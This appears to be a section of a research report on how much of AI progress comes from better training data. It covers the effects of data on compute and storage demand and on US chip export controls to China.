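A rate of 10 times a year would also mean a million-fold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart. Ho doubts that the differences in their design could explain so much, and suggests that some improvements save more compute at larger scales and that the data got much better.

### Gains that grow with scale

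Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They replaced a small Transformer's modern components with older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements cut compute by less than a factor of 2. Together, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer, they cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate factors would have given 21.7, so the savings overlap.

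The switch from the LSTM mattered more as models grew. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it made training about 77 times more efficient at the compute budgets of 2017 and, by extrapolation, 352 times at those of 2023. Splitting compute better between model size and data, as the Chinchilla paper recommended, multiplies the gain by 3.7, and the other improvements multiply it by 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360 times, which is still a factor of 6.5 below the earlier estimate.

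The experiments don't support attributing the missing factor of 6.5 to data. Gundlach and colleagues list data selection as one possible cause, along with better ways of splitting text into tokens, a long tail of small innovations, and errors in their own extrapolation. One coauthor has since repeated that the unexplained part need not come from data. Extrapolation errors could easily account for the whole gap. When the team changed the difference in slope between the two designs by 25%, the explained gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. An earlier version of the paper explained a gain of 6,930 times, which left a gap of only about a factor of 3.

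Even if data explained the whole gap, the gap still wouldn't measure data's contribution to useful abilities. Both papers measure how well models predict a fixed kind of text, and better data can improve exam results without improving those predictions, as FineWeb-Edu did.

### The case for data

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, makes the opposite case in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Millidge observes that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better on tests, and attributes the difference mainly to data. Qwen3 trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and question-and-answer text that resembles those tests, while Llama 2 trained mostly on web pages. Developers also pay heavily for such data. Two labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had about $1 billion in revenue, most of it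 apparently from large AI laboratories.

This argument is based on experience, and Millidge calls the evidence "theoretically just vibes". Qwen3 also trained on many more tokens than Llama 2, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of data quality from that of quantity. But Millidge proposed a good test, which is to train old and new model designs on old and new datasets with the same compute.

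### Crossing seven recipes with seven datasets

Patel and Han (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published training recipe (the model's design, its optimizer and settings such as the learning rate) and one public text corpus. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The corpora range from OpenWebText, a set of pages linked from Reddit, to the heavily filtered Ultra-FineWeb.

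Patel and Han trained models from scratch at five budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. For each combination of recipe and corpus, they looked for the model size that made the best use of the compute. They split text into tokens the same way in every run. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, because some corpora are easier to predict than others and comparing losses would have been unfair. They repeated the runs behind each scaling curve at least three times with different random starting points.

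At 10^19 FLOP, the change in data from 2019 to 2025 gave a compute multiplier of 12.0, and the change in recipes gave 3.7. Compounded over six years, these are annual multipliers of 1.51 for data and 1.24 for recipes.

Patel and Han compared the 2019 recipe and corpus directly with those of 2025 and found a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. Their error range of one standard deviation, 1.49 to 1.65 times a year, corresponds to 11 to 20 times over the same period. If the two gains were independent, they would multiply to about 44 times (12.0 × 3.7), which is far above that range. The gains therefore overlap, as they did in the experiments with older model components.

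Because of this overlap, data's share depends on which improvement comes first. In the table, both single factors start from the 2019 combination, and shares are on a logarithmic scale so that multipliers add.

| Order of change | First gain | Second gain | Data's share of the 15-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data, then new recipe | 12.0 from data | 1.25 from the recipe | 92% |
| New recipe, then new data | 3.7 from the recipe | 4.1 from data | 52% |

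Data accounts for at least half of the gain in either order, so the article's title is still accurate. But the claim that data contributed 3.24 times as much as models (12.0 divided by 3.7) does not hold, because it treats the factors as separate.

Patel and Han describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent because the sum of a fixed effect for each recipe and a fixed effect for each corpus explains 88% of the variation in test scores. They tested a grid of 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, with one run each. Their result measures scores rather than compute, and scores do not change linearly with compute, so the gains in score can add up fairly well even if the compute savings overlap.

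The choice of tests probably favours the newer corpora. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes scientific papers, code and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think such specialized text helps little with multiple-choice questions in plain English, and they expect other tests, such as coding, to give very different numbers.

The experiment also leaves out several ways in which data has improved. At 10^19 FLOP, a model at the Chinchilla ratio trains on only about 6 billion tokens. Even OpenWebText, with about 9 billion, is large enough for that, so the experiment does not measure the benefit of newer corpora being bigger. Patel and Han also did not test synthetic data or examples written by experts, the kinds of data Millidge considers most important.

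### Why large models may gain less

The largest run in this experiment used almost four million times less compute than Llama 3.1 405B. Patel and Han give two reasons why better data might save less compute at that scale. First, small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, whereas a large model may be able to train on it without losing much. Second, strict filtering leaves too few tokens for a large model, which then has to repeat them dozens of times. The second problem is worse for today's leading models because, according to Patel and Han, developers train them on up to 100 times as many tokens as the Chinchilla proportions imply.

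The evidence on repetition in the previous section supports the second reason, at least for very many passes. The first reason is more speculative, and the experiment doesn't test it.

Recipes may also matter more at large scales. Many changes in model design were meant to keep large runs from failing or running out of chip memory, and a small experiment doesn't measure this benefit. Patel and Han conclude that the main contribution of better recipes may have been to make large amounts of compute usable at all. So data could account for most of the gain at 10^19 FLOP but much less of it in the largest runs.

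Ho counters that models improved a great deal in the year before the 2026 reassessment even though training compute hardly grew, which is hard to explain by improvements that need more scale. Better data can explain it, but so can better post-training methods.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things:

| Estimate | What it covers | Measure | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
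| Ho and colleagues | Model design and data, without post-training | Loss on standard texts | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Mostly model design | Loss on web text | 2.1 | 1.8 to 2.6 if the slopes differ by 25% more or less |
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and web corpora | Ten easy tests | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho's best guess) | All training, including post-training | Judgment based on several methods | 10 | 2 to 50 |

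The narrow range for Patel and Han reflects only random variation between their runs. The choice of tests, corpora or scale could change the result much more. Epoch AI has also updated the data behind the 2024 estimate and now gives a much wider interval for it, from 1.5 to 64 times a year.

### Who benefits from a cheaper run

Tucker and colleagues described the access and performance effects for data. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) extended them to developers' spending on training compute. In the paper's model, hardware determines how many operations a developer gets per dollar, and algorithms determine how much performance those operations produce. Cheaper chips and better algorithms therefore each have both an access effect and a performance effect.

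Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large developer, a secondary company and an actor with very little compute. To add numbers to their example, suppose the three can use 10^26, 10^24 and 10^22 FLOP respectively on a training run, and a new capability requires 10^27 FLOP with current methods. The table shows each actor's effective compute, which is the amount they would have needed for the same performance before the improvement.

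| Compute multiplier | Large developer | Smaller company | University group | Who can train the capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^26 | 10^24 | 10^22 | Nobody |
| 10 | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^23 | Large developer |
| 1,000 | 10^29 | 10^27 | 10^25 | Large developer and smaller company |
| 100,000 | 10^31 | 10^29 | 10^27 | All three |

The large developer gets the capability first and always has 100 times the effective compute of the smaller company. The smaller company's wait depends heavily on the annual rate of improvement. A further 100-fold gain takes two years at 10 times a year, between four and five years at 2.7 times, and about ten years at 1.57 times.

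The three runs together use the same amount of actual compute in every row, about 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP, because the actors spend their whole budgets and take the entire efficiency gain as better performance. Efficiency affects total demand only if it changes how much they spend or leads someone to train a model who otherwise would not have.

Pilz and colleagues discuss several complications that affect spending. Performance on some tasks has a ceiling. For example, programs have recognized handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a developer has little reason to spend more on this task, and smaller actors catch up. But in trading or litigation, a slight lead over a rival can be worth a lot, which gives leaders a reason to keep spending. Budgets have also grown, with AI companies' investment rising thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021.

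Developers may also benefit unevenly. Design improvements favour the largest developers if they save more compute at larger scales, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer. Better data could favour smaller developers if it helps small models most, especially when the corpus is public. But the most valuable data may be private, and large developers can more easily afford to produce it.

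### When savings lead to more use

Economists call the extra consumption that follows an efficiency gain the rebound effect. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute, and better data cuts the amount needed for the same models to 25, an expected saving of 75 units. If the developer then trains more or larger models and uses 60 units in total, the extra 35 units cancel 47% of the expected saving, a rebound of 47%. If it uses 100 units, the rebound is 100% and nothing is saved. If it uses more than 100, the efficiency gain has increased total use, which is called the Jevons paradox.

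With a fixed budget and a constant price of compute, the rebound is exactly 100%, as in the example with three actors. If the budget can change, the outcome depends on what extra performance earns. A simple model treats the developer's profit as:

profit = V(m × C) − p × C

C is the compute the developer buys, p is its price per operation, m is the compute multiplier, and V is the revenue from a model with effective compute m × C. The developer keeps buying compute as long as the additional compute brings in more revenue than it costs.

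Suppose every doubling of effective compute adds $100 million in revenue. A multiplier of 4 then gives the developer two doublings, worth $200 million, without buying more chips. But the next doubling still requires twice as many chips and earns $100 million, so the best amount to buy stays the same. If later doublings earn more than earlier ones, for instance because models become reliable enough to do whole jobs, better data raises demand for compute. If they earn less, because the model is already good enough for its customers, demand falls.

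This model assumes a single developer with unlimited credit. Competition could raise spending further, since a company that keeps its savings may fall behind one that spends them on a better AI system. A shortage of chips or electricity would hold spending down, whatever level is optimal in the model.

### What share of compute better data can save

Even before any rebound, the possible saving is limited because final training runs use a small part of developers' compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, but only 9.6% of it on the final runs of released models. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their R&D compute spending before going public. Final runs made up 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million.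 The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the FLOP, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often. The figures for the Chinese companies depend on rough estimates for some models. Leaving out MiniMax's video models, for example, lowers its share to about 12%.

Inference, or running finished models for users, takes much of the remaining compute. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025. If final runs still took about a tenth of the research half, they used about 5% of the total. The table shows how a multiplier of 4 would affect a developer with these proportions.

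| Scenario | Final runs | Other research | Inference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 5 | 45 | 50 | 100 |
| Only final runs shrink | 1.25 | 45 | 50 | 96.25 |
| All research shrinks equally | 1.25 | 11.25 | 50 | 62.5 |
| Only final runs shrink, and use of the model grows by 20% | 1.25 | 45 | 60 | 106.25 |

If better data shortens only the final run, total compute falls by less than 4%, and a 7.5% rise in use would cancel the saving. The third scenario is possible in principle, since many experiments are small training runs. But researchers who can run experiments with less compute usually have more ideas to try. Producing the better data also takes compute, which counts as research in these accounts.

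Better data can also reduce inference compute if the developer uses it to make the model smaller. Under the scaling law from the earlier example, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 144 billion tokens reaches a loss of 2.17. If curation triples the value of each token, a model with 2 billion parameters trained on about 504 billion tokens reaches the same loss with the same training compute. The smaller model then needs about 70% less compute for every answer. For a developer that spends half its compute on inference, this could save far more compute than shortening the training run would. However, the developer needs enough good text to train on the extra tokens, and cheaper answers may lead people to use the model more.

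Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* explains why neither training nor inference should dominate a developer's compute use. A developer can usually improve results by using more compute for training or more each time the model runs. If one use is much larger than the other, shifting some compute to the smaller one tends to improve results. So a developer that needs less compute for training has a reason to move some of the freed compute to inference instead of giving up chips.

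The leading developers also use only part of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the total at the end of 2025. On the proportions above, its final training runs used well under 1% of it. Epoch AI's central estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's superintelligence laboratory and SpaceXAI add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100 chips, or roughly 30% of a world total of around 20 million. Much of the rest runs other kinds of AI, such as recommendation systems, which savings in language-model training may not affect.

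### Rising demand and its causes

Demand for AI compute has grown quickly while training has become more efficient. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about 6 times in 2023. OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and it has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

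The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that electricity use by data centres will double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, and that AI facilities will account for about three quarters of the increase. It expects shortages of grid connections, chip packaging, memory and power equipment to limit growth. Money may also limit it. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* noted in June 2026 that capital spending by five of the largest technology companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

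Budgets can therefore change a lot over several years, but supply can limit compute use in the short run. While chips are scarce, if a developer becomes more efficient and gives some up, someone else will probably use them. Efficiency then changes what the chips are used for but has little effect on how many are running.

Efficiency did not necessarily cause this growth. Chips now provide more computing power per dollar, around a billion people use ChatGPT, and companies are competing for a market they expect to be very large. Each of these would raise demand even if training methods had not improved. Growing compute budgets could also be producing some of the measured efficiency gains, since some improvements may help only at large scales. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that compute, rather than the passage of time, may explain most of the efficiency progress in the period they studied.

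The effect of better data on total demand for compute depends on how much compute the world would use if data had not improved. Developers might need more chips to build the models they have now. Or those models might never have become good enough to attract so many users and investors, in which case demand would be lower. The rise in chip sales is consistent with both possibilities.

The size of a single training run can reveal little about total demand for compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* found that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, while data centre construction continued. OpenAI had shifted its effort to post-training on a smaller model. The smaller training run therefore didn't mean that OpenAI needed fewer chips, but one company's decision during an investment boom can't show that efficiency increased its demand.

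Better evidence would come from a change in data efficiency unrelated to developers' plans, perhaps the release of a much better public corpus. The corpus would help developers working in the languages and fields it covers and do little for others. Researchers could compare the two groups' total compute use, including experiments and inference, before and after the release. If both groups had followed the same trend before the release and the first group's use grew faster afterwards, that would be evidence of a rebound above 100%. Slower growth than in the second group would suggest that efficiency had saved some compute.

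Company records could answer the question more directly. A developer that measures a multiplier of 2 for a new dataset must decide whether to shorten the planned run, enlarge the model or change its order for chips. Records of many such decisions, with the budgets set before and after the measurement, would show how much of the saving developers keep. Pricing data could help answer the same question for inference. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. To learn how users respond, researchers would need to know how much more users bought after a price cut on an otherwise unchanged model.

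## What better data does to storage demand

Better data can cut the compute needed for a training run several-fold, but it rarely cuts a developer's storage by much. Developers usually keep the raw collection after filtering it, and the training text takes up well under 1% of the storage in a large data centre. Storage demand depends more on how many copies people keep and on how much data finished models generate.

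### What an AI developer stores

A developer starts with a raw pool of data and makes curated versions of it. During training, it saves checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model that let a run restart after a failure. It also keeps logs of training runs and users' conversations, along with text or images that its models generate. When a model answers a user, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. If this inference cache outgrows the chip's memory, some of it can be moved to flash drives.

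The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) lists the size of one checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model as 980 GB, or 14 bytes per parameter. In *Data Storage Innovations for Scalable AI Infrastructure*, a presentation from the chipmaker Marvell, Haratsch estimates that the cache for one user of DeepSeek V4 Pro can reach about 350 GB if the conversation fills the model's million-token limit.

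| Stored data | Example | What curation can do |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pool | 370 TB for DataComp-LM | Shrink it, if the developer deletes the rejected text |
| Curated versions | About 6 TB for 4.1 trillion tokens | Shrink each version, though every new filter adds one |
| Checkpoints | 980 GB for 70 billion parameters | Shrink them, if better data allows a smaller model |
| Logs | Depends on the number of users | Nothing directly |
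| Generated data | About 3 TB for the rewritten text in Nemotron-CC | Often adds to it |
| Inference caches | Up to 350 GB for one user | Shrink them, if better data allows a smaller model |

A thousand users with full caches would need 350 TB, nearly as much as the whole DataComp-LM pool. But few conversations get long enough to fill a cache, and the caches are temporary.

Most checkpoints are temporary too. Haratsch describes a 30-day run that saves a model with 1.6 trillion parameters every 30 minutes. That makes 1,440 checkpoints of up to 12.8 TB each, or up to about 18 petabytes (PB, thousands of terabytes) in total. Haratsch's presentation gives a total of more than 50 PB, which doesn't follow from its inputs, but only about 200 TB of this is permanent. If better data halves the length of the run, it also halves the number of checkpoints, but the developer still needs almost as many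 drives because it deletes old checkpoints during the run.

### Text takes very little space

The compressed pool from Li and colleagues holds 240 trillion tokens in 370 TB, or 1.54 bytes per token. At that rate, the 2.6 trillion tokens for their longest run take 4 TB. Training programs usually read tokens as uncompressed numbers, for which Haratsch allows 2 bytes each. At that size, the 33 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek V4 Pro take 66 TB. Two bytes can distinguish only 65,536 different tokens, so a model with a larger vocabulary needs more space per token.

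Training clusters have far more storage than tokenized training text needs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a Meta system with 240 PB on 7,500 servers. The largest Llama 3 model trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which at 2 bytes each would fill about 1/7,700 of that storage. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) describes a smaller cluster with almost 3 PB of flash, though IBM did its crawling and filtering elsewhere. Haratsch's generic planning figures for current data centres are over 100 PB for a cluster and over an exabyte (1,000 PB) for a campus.

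Meta's system has so many drives partly for speed. It can write 2 TB per second continuously and 7 TB per second at its peak, yet checkpoints still saturate it for short periods. At 14 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of the 405-billion-parameter model would be 5.7 TB and take about three seconds to write at the continuous rate. With a tenth of the servers, it would take about half a minute, and thousands of chips might have to wait.

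Reading the training text takes little bandwidth by comparison. If the 2.6-trillion-token run used a thousand H100 chips, it would last about 69 hours and read 21 MB per second, which a single hard disk can supply. Halving the number of tokens would therefore save a lot of chip time but wouldn't reduce the number of storage servers needed.

### Curation adds copies first

The filtered DataComp-LM set of 4.1 trillion tokens adds 6 TB in compressed form and another 8 TB in tokenized form for training, so curation raises total storage by about 4%. If the developer then deleted the unfiltered pool, storage would fall by 96%.

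Developers have good reasons to keep the data they filter out. A better filter may appear next year, and a coding model needs text that a filter for general knowledge removes. The FineWeb team needed the text it had removed to show that its deduplication was harmful. Downloading the data again may not work, since more than a fifth of the images in one DataComp pool had disappeared from the web by June 2024.

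Someone who downloads a finished corpus doesn't need to store the pool, which matters for small research groups. Li and colleagues restricted the size of the pools in their contest partly because participants have limited bandwidth and disk space. The smallest pool, with 469 billion tokens, takes about 0.7 TB, and the largest about 24 TB. But each download of the 6 TB corpus creates another copy, and about 60 copies take up as much space as the original pool.

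### Counting copies of ImageNet

Images need much more space than text. In the ImageNet files that Park and colleagues used, an average photograph takes up 109 kB, as much as about 71,000 tokens of compressed text. Deleting images therefore frees more space than deleting text, but the number of copies still matters most.

Wilson and colleagues estimated the energy used to store ImageNet-1K. From a sample of conference papers and a count of publications that mention ImageNet, they inferred 46,179 training runs between 2017 and 2025. They assumed that each run left one copy of 130 GB and that storing a terabyte for a year takes 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh):

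46,179 × 0.13 TB × 60 kWh per TB = 360,000 kWh, or 360 MWh

The training runs themselves used an estimated 5.46 GWh, about 15 times as much as storage, but the training figure covers nine years and the storage figure covers one. Storing one copy of the dataset uses 7.8 kWh a year, while a training run of 300 passes uses 118 kWh, so the copy would have to stay on a disk for about 15 years to use as much energy as one run.

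One copy per run is a guess, and it could be wrong in either direction. Researchers in the same laboratory often share a copy, but they may also keep it for years. Wilson and colleagues counted over 2.5 million downloads of ImageNet-1K and its variants from Hugging Face, 55 times their number of runs, though many downloads are probably short-lived. The table applies their energy figure to other assumptions:

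| Assumption | Storage energy |
|---|---|
| One copy per run, kept for a year | 360 MWh |
| One copy for every ten runs, kept for a year | 36 MWh |
| One copy per run, kept from the year of the run to the end of 2025 | About 1,330 MWh |
| One copy for every ten downloads, kept for three months | At most about 490 MWh |

Even the highest figure for storage energy is only a quarter of the training energy. At that figure, removing 25% of the images would save about 330 MWh in storage and at least 1,300 MWh in training. Sharing each copy among ten runs would save 90% of the storage energy without removing any images.

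The last assumption in the table comes from *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, in which Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) applied it to some 550,000 datasets on Hugging Face. They estimate that the company has used about 1 GWh to store the datasets and that users have used more than 2 TWh to store their own copies. They call the estimate for users a lower bound, but it looks too high, probably because many downloads fetch only part of a large dataset. At 60 kWh per terabyte per year, 2 TWh would store about 130 exabytes for three months. If that is a tenth of what people downloaded, they downloaded the equivalent of 3.6 million copies of the entire DataComp-LM pool. It is still believable that users' copies take more energy to store than the company's, since a popular dataset has one host and thousands of users.

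### Video and simulations

Storage can limit what video a developer trains on. Ego4D, a collection that researchers recorded for AI, has 3,670 hours of video filmed from the wearer's point of view. It would take about 8 TB as high-definition video compressed to 5 megabits per second, but about 2.5 PB as uncompressed frames, so developers store the compressed files and use processor time to decode them on every training pass. A million hours at the compressed rate would need 2.3 PB, six times the space of the DataComp-LM text pool.

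Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so a developer can often train on one frame per second instead of 30. This cuts the number of images by 97% but saves a much smaller share of the bytes, because compression already stores mostly the differences between frames.

Simulations can produce data faster than a supercomputer can write it to disk. Suppose a turbulence simulation uses a cubic grid with 4,096 points along each side and stores four 4-byte numbers at each point. One snapshot takes 1.1 TB, and a thousand take 1.1 PB. At 10 GB per second, reading them all once for a training pass would take about 30 hours.

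With MaxEnt, the sampling method described earlier, researchers first have to store the whole simulation. Selecting while the simulation runs avoids this:

1. The simulation calculates the next state of the flow and holds it in memory.
2. A second program summarizes each block of the flow, for example by how often each density occurs.
3. It compares these summaries with those of the blocks it has already saved.
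4. It writes the most unusual blocks to disk, along with a random sample of the others.
5. The simulation overwrites the rest with the next state.

Keeping a tenth of the blocks would reduce 1.1 PB to 110 TB and cut the time spent writing data by the same factor. The summaries take some computing time, but the larger drawback is that researchers who later need a discarded block have to run the simulation again. MaxEnt didn't consistently beat random sampling in training, so the fourth step includes a random sample rather than relying on such a rule alone.

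Researchers can also send each snapshot straight to a model in training without storing it. The model then trains on each snapshot once, unless researchers keep some in memory for reuse.

### Training on compressed data

If disk space is the limit, it is much better to store each image in fewer bytes than to delete some of the images. SeiT, the method from Park and colleagues, stores an image as 1,024 codes, each from a set of 391, so the average image takes up 1.1 kB. It reached 74.0% accuracy with about 1% of the original storage. To match that accuracy, the researchers needed 6% of the storage when they reduced the resolution, 8% when they used stronger JPEG compression, and 40% when they deleted images at random. Choosing the images by a score instead of at random also took about 40%.

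Producing the codes with a model trained on a larger image collection reduced the loss of accuracy from almost eight points to 3.4. Park and colleagues also trained a model first on codes for 11 million images from the larger ImageNet-21k and then on the full ImageNet-1K files. The codes took up 14.1 GB, compared with 1.4 TB for the original images. Accuracy rose from 81.8% to 82.8%, while total storage rose only from 140 to 156 GB.

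*dreaMLearning* (Zhao, Karras and colleagues, 2025) compresses data almost without loss by splitting each item into a part that many items share and a part that varies. It stores each shared part once and can retrieve any single item without unpacking the rest. For colour images, it first converts pixels into frequencies, which makes similarities easier to find and causes only small rounding errors. During training, it draws a new random 10% of the images for every pass.

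The table compares this with other ways of training on 10% of the images at a time. TDDS selects a fixed subset, and its storage figure assumes that the developer deletes everything else.

| Training data | Storage, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Storage, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 100% | 95.2% | 100% | 78.2% |
| New random 10% for every pass | 100% | 90.2% | 100% | 69.7% |
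| dreaMLearning | 80% | 90.2% | 73% | 69.7% |
| Fixed 10% chosen by TDDS | 10% | 85.2% | 10% | 51.9% |

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, dreaMLearning cut storage to 58% and reached 99.1% accuracy, compared with 99.3% for the full dataset. It cut training time to 11% of the usual on all three datasets, but plain random sampling did the same, so the compression itself saves only storage. Saving training time can also conflict with saving storage, because drawing a new subset for every pass gives better accuracy for the same training time but requires the developer to keep every image.

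### The shortage of disks and flash

Storage became scarce in 2026. By early in the year, the hard disk makers Western Digital and Seagate and the flash drive maker SanDisk had already committed their capacity for all of 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Storage becomes more strategic amid AI buildout*. In July, Hsiao (2026) reported sharply higher revenue and profit at Seagate in *Seagate forecasts strong 1Q growth on sustained AI-driven cloud demand*. By October, Seagate had allocated most of its supply of nearline disks (the high-capacity kind that data centres use) through 2028, according to 鲍 (2026) in *希捷电话会*, a Chinese account of the company's earnings call. Seagate expects to ship about 25% more capacity each year by fitting more data on each disk, not by making more disks.

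*Worldwide External Enterprise Storage Systems Market Accelerates to 22.7% Growth* (Seminara and Fernandez, 2026) attributes the growth in the first quarter partly to AI, but also to higher component prices and to companies replacing old equipment after a delay. The 22.7% is growth in revenue, which includes price increases, so it overstates the growth in capacity. Analysts at the research company IDC expect prices to keep rising through 2027.

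None of these sources gives the share of demand that comes from training sets. Western Digital (2026) attributes demand to "virtually every AI workload", from training to robots, and in a later call transcribed by Stock Alarm it also named ordinary cloud services. IDC lists training and inference together. Several companies emphasize inference. SanDisk's chief executive singled it out as a cause of rising flash demand, and Barchart's *WDC Q1 Deep Dive* reports that Western Digital expects more demand as work shifts from training to inference and AI agents, which generate and retain more data. Haratsch also expects inference to become the main long-term driver. But these companies sell storage or chips for it, and they don't break the demand down into caches, logs and generated content.

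Disk shipments allow a rough check on how much training text adds to storage demand. Seagate alone shipped 220 exabytes in the quarter that ended on 2 October 2026, and 90% of that went to data centres. The data-centre share could hold more than 500,000 copies of the DataComp-LM pool, so text for training language models cannot explain a shortage on that scale. Private video collections could account for more, but filling the same disks would take about 200 collections of an exabyte each.

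Better filtering of training text will therefore do little to relieve the shortage. As with chips, any disks one developer doesn't buy will probably go to another buyer while supply is short. Better filtering could also add to demand. A rebound in the use of models would generate more logs and content, and better filters give companies a reason to keep those logs, because old conversations may contain useful training examples.

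## The argument that better data weakens chip export controls

If better data lets developers do more with the same chips, it also helps developers who can't buy more chips. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022, and critics argue that more efficient training undermines the restrictions. Data efficiency does help Chinese developers reach a given level of performance sooner. Whether that defeats the controls depends on what they are meant to achieve and on how much of a developer's computing goes into training.

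### The controls in late 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the chip export rules and grants licences. Its first rules let Nvidia sell China the H800, which according to RAND matched the performance of the banned H100. BIS did not close this gap until October 2023. A rule from January 2025 would have extended licensing to most of the world, but BIS never enforced it.

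In December 2025, President Trump loosened the controls by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January, sets the terms. It rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly how many trillion operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. If a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second, officials consider each application to export it to China on its merits. For chips at or above either limit, they start from a presumption of refusal.

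The exporter must also meet several conditions. For example, shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States, and they may not delay any American order.

AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the first detailed licensing figures. From December 2025 to May 2026, companies asked to ship over 3.4 million chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000. The approved chips would provide about 4% of the world's AI compute, based on the Epoch AI estimate in an earlier section, but far fewer have arrived. Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026) reports that a US official said in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. Several large Chinese internet companies have since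 obtained about 10,000 H200s each, according to Reuters, and Nvidia has stopped shipping the chip.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will provide a lot of computing power to companies based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) puts the number of embargoed countries at more than 20, including China. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops.

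| Route | Policy in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| H200s and weaker chips, shipped from the United States to China | Licence, case by case |
| More powerful chips, shipped to China | Licence, normally refused |
| Chips for Chinese companies' own facilities in other countries | Licence, normally refused |
| Chips for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | Licence, case by case |
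| Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence, with an exception for American companies |

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for the fourth route at a combined 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200s, in one data centre or several linked ones. At the speed of the DataComp-LM runs, that many H200s could do about 10^25 FLOP in a year, roughly a quarter of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. A Chinese company with a compute multiplier of 4 over Meta's methods could therefore match that model within a year without crossing the threshold. As training becomes more efficient, the same limit on chips allows more capable models.

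### The argument in five steps

The case against the controls has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Better data reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability.
2. The reduction is large at the scale of the models that matter.
3. Chinese developers can get the data, or the methods for producing it.
4. The controls exist to keep certain capabilities out of China.
5. So the controls lose force as data improves.

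The evidence for the first premise is good. In the fairest comparisons between language models, better data gave multipliers of 2 to 3 over corpora that were already well curated. These figures come mostly from tests of general knowledge and school-type exams, while the US government worries about weapons and cyberattacks. But developers can curate data for whatever they want the model to do, as the experiments with text matched to particular benchmarks showed. The premise therefore holds for one capability at a time, with a different multiplier for each.

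The second premise is much weaker. A developer with a tenth of its rival's compute needs a multiplier of 10 to make up the difference. In Patel and Han's experiment, six years of improvements in public text gave a multiplier of 12, but only in very small runs. Strict filtering may save much less compute, or none, when training a large model, once the good text runs out.

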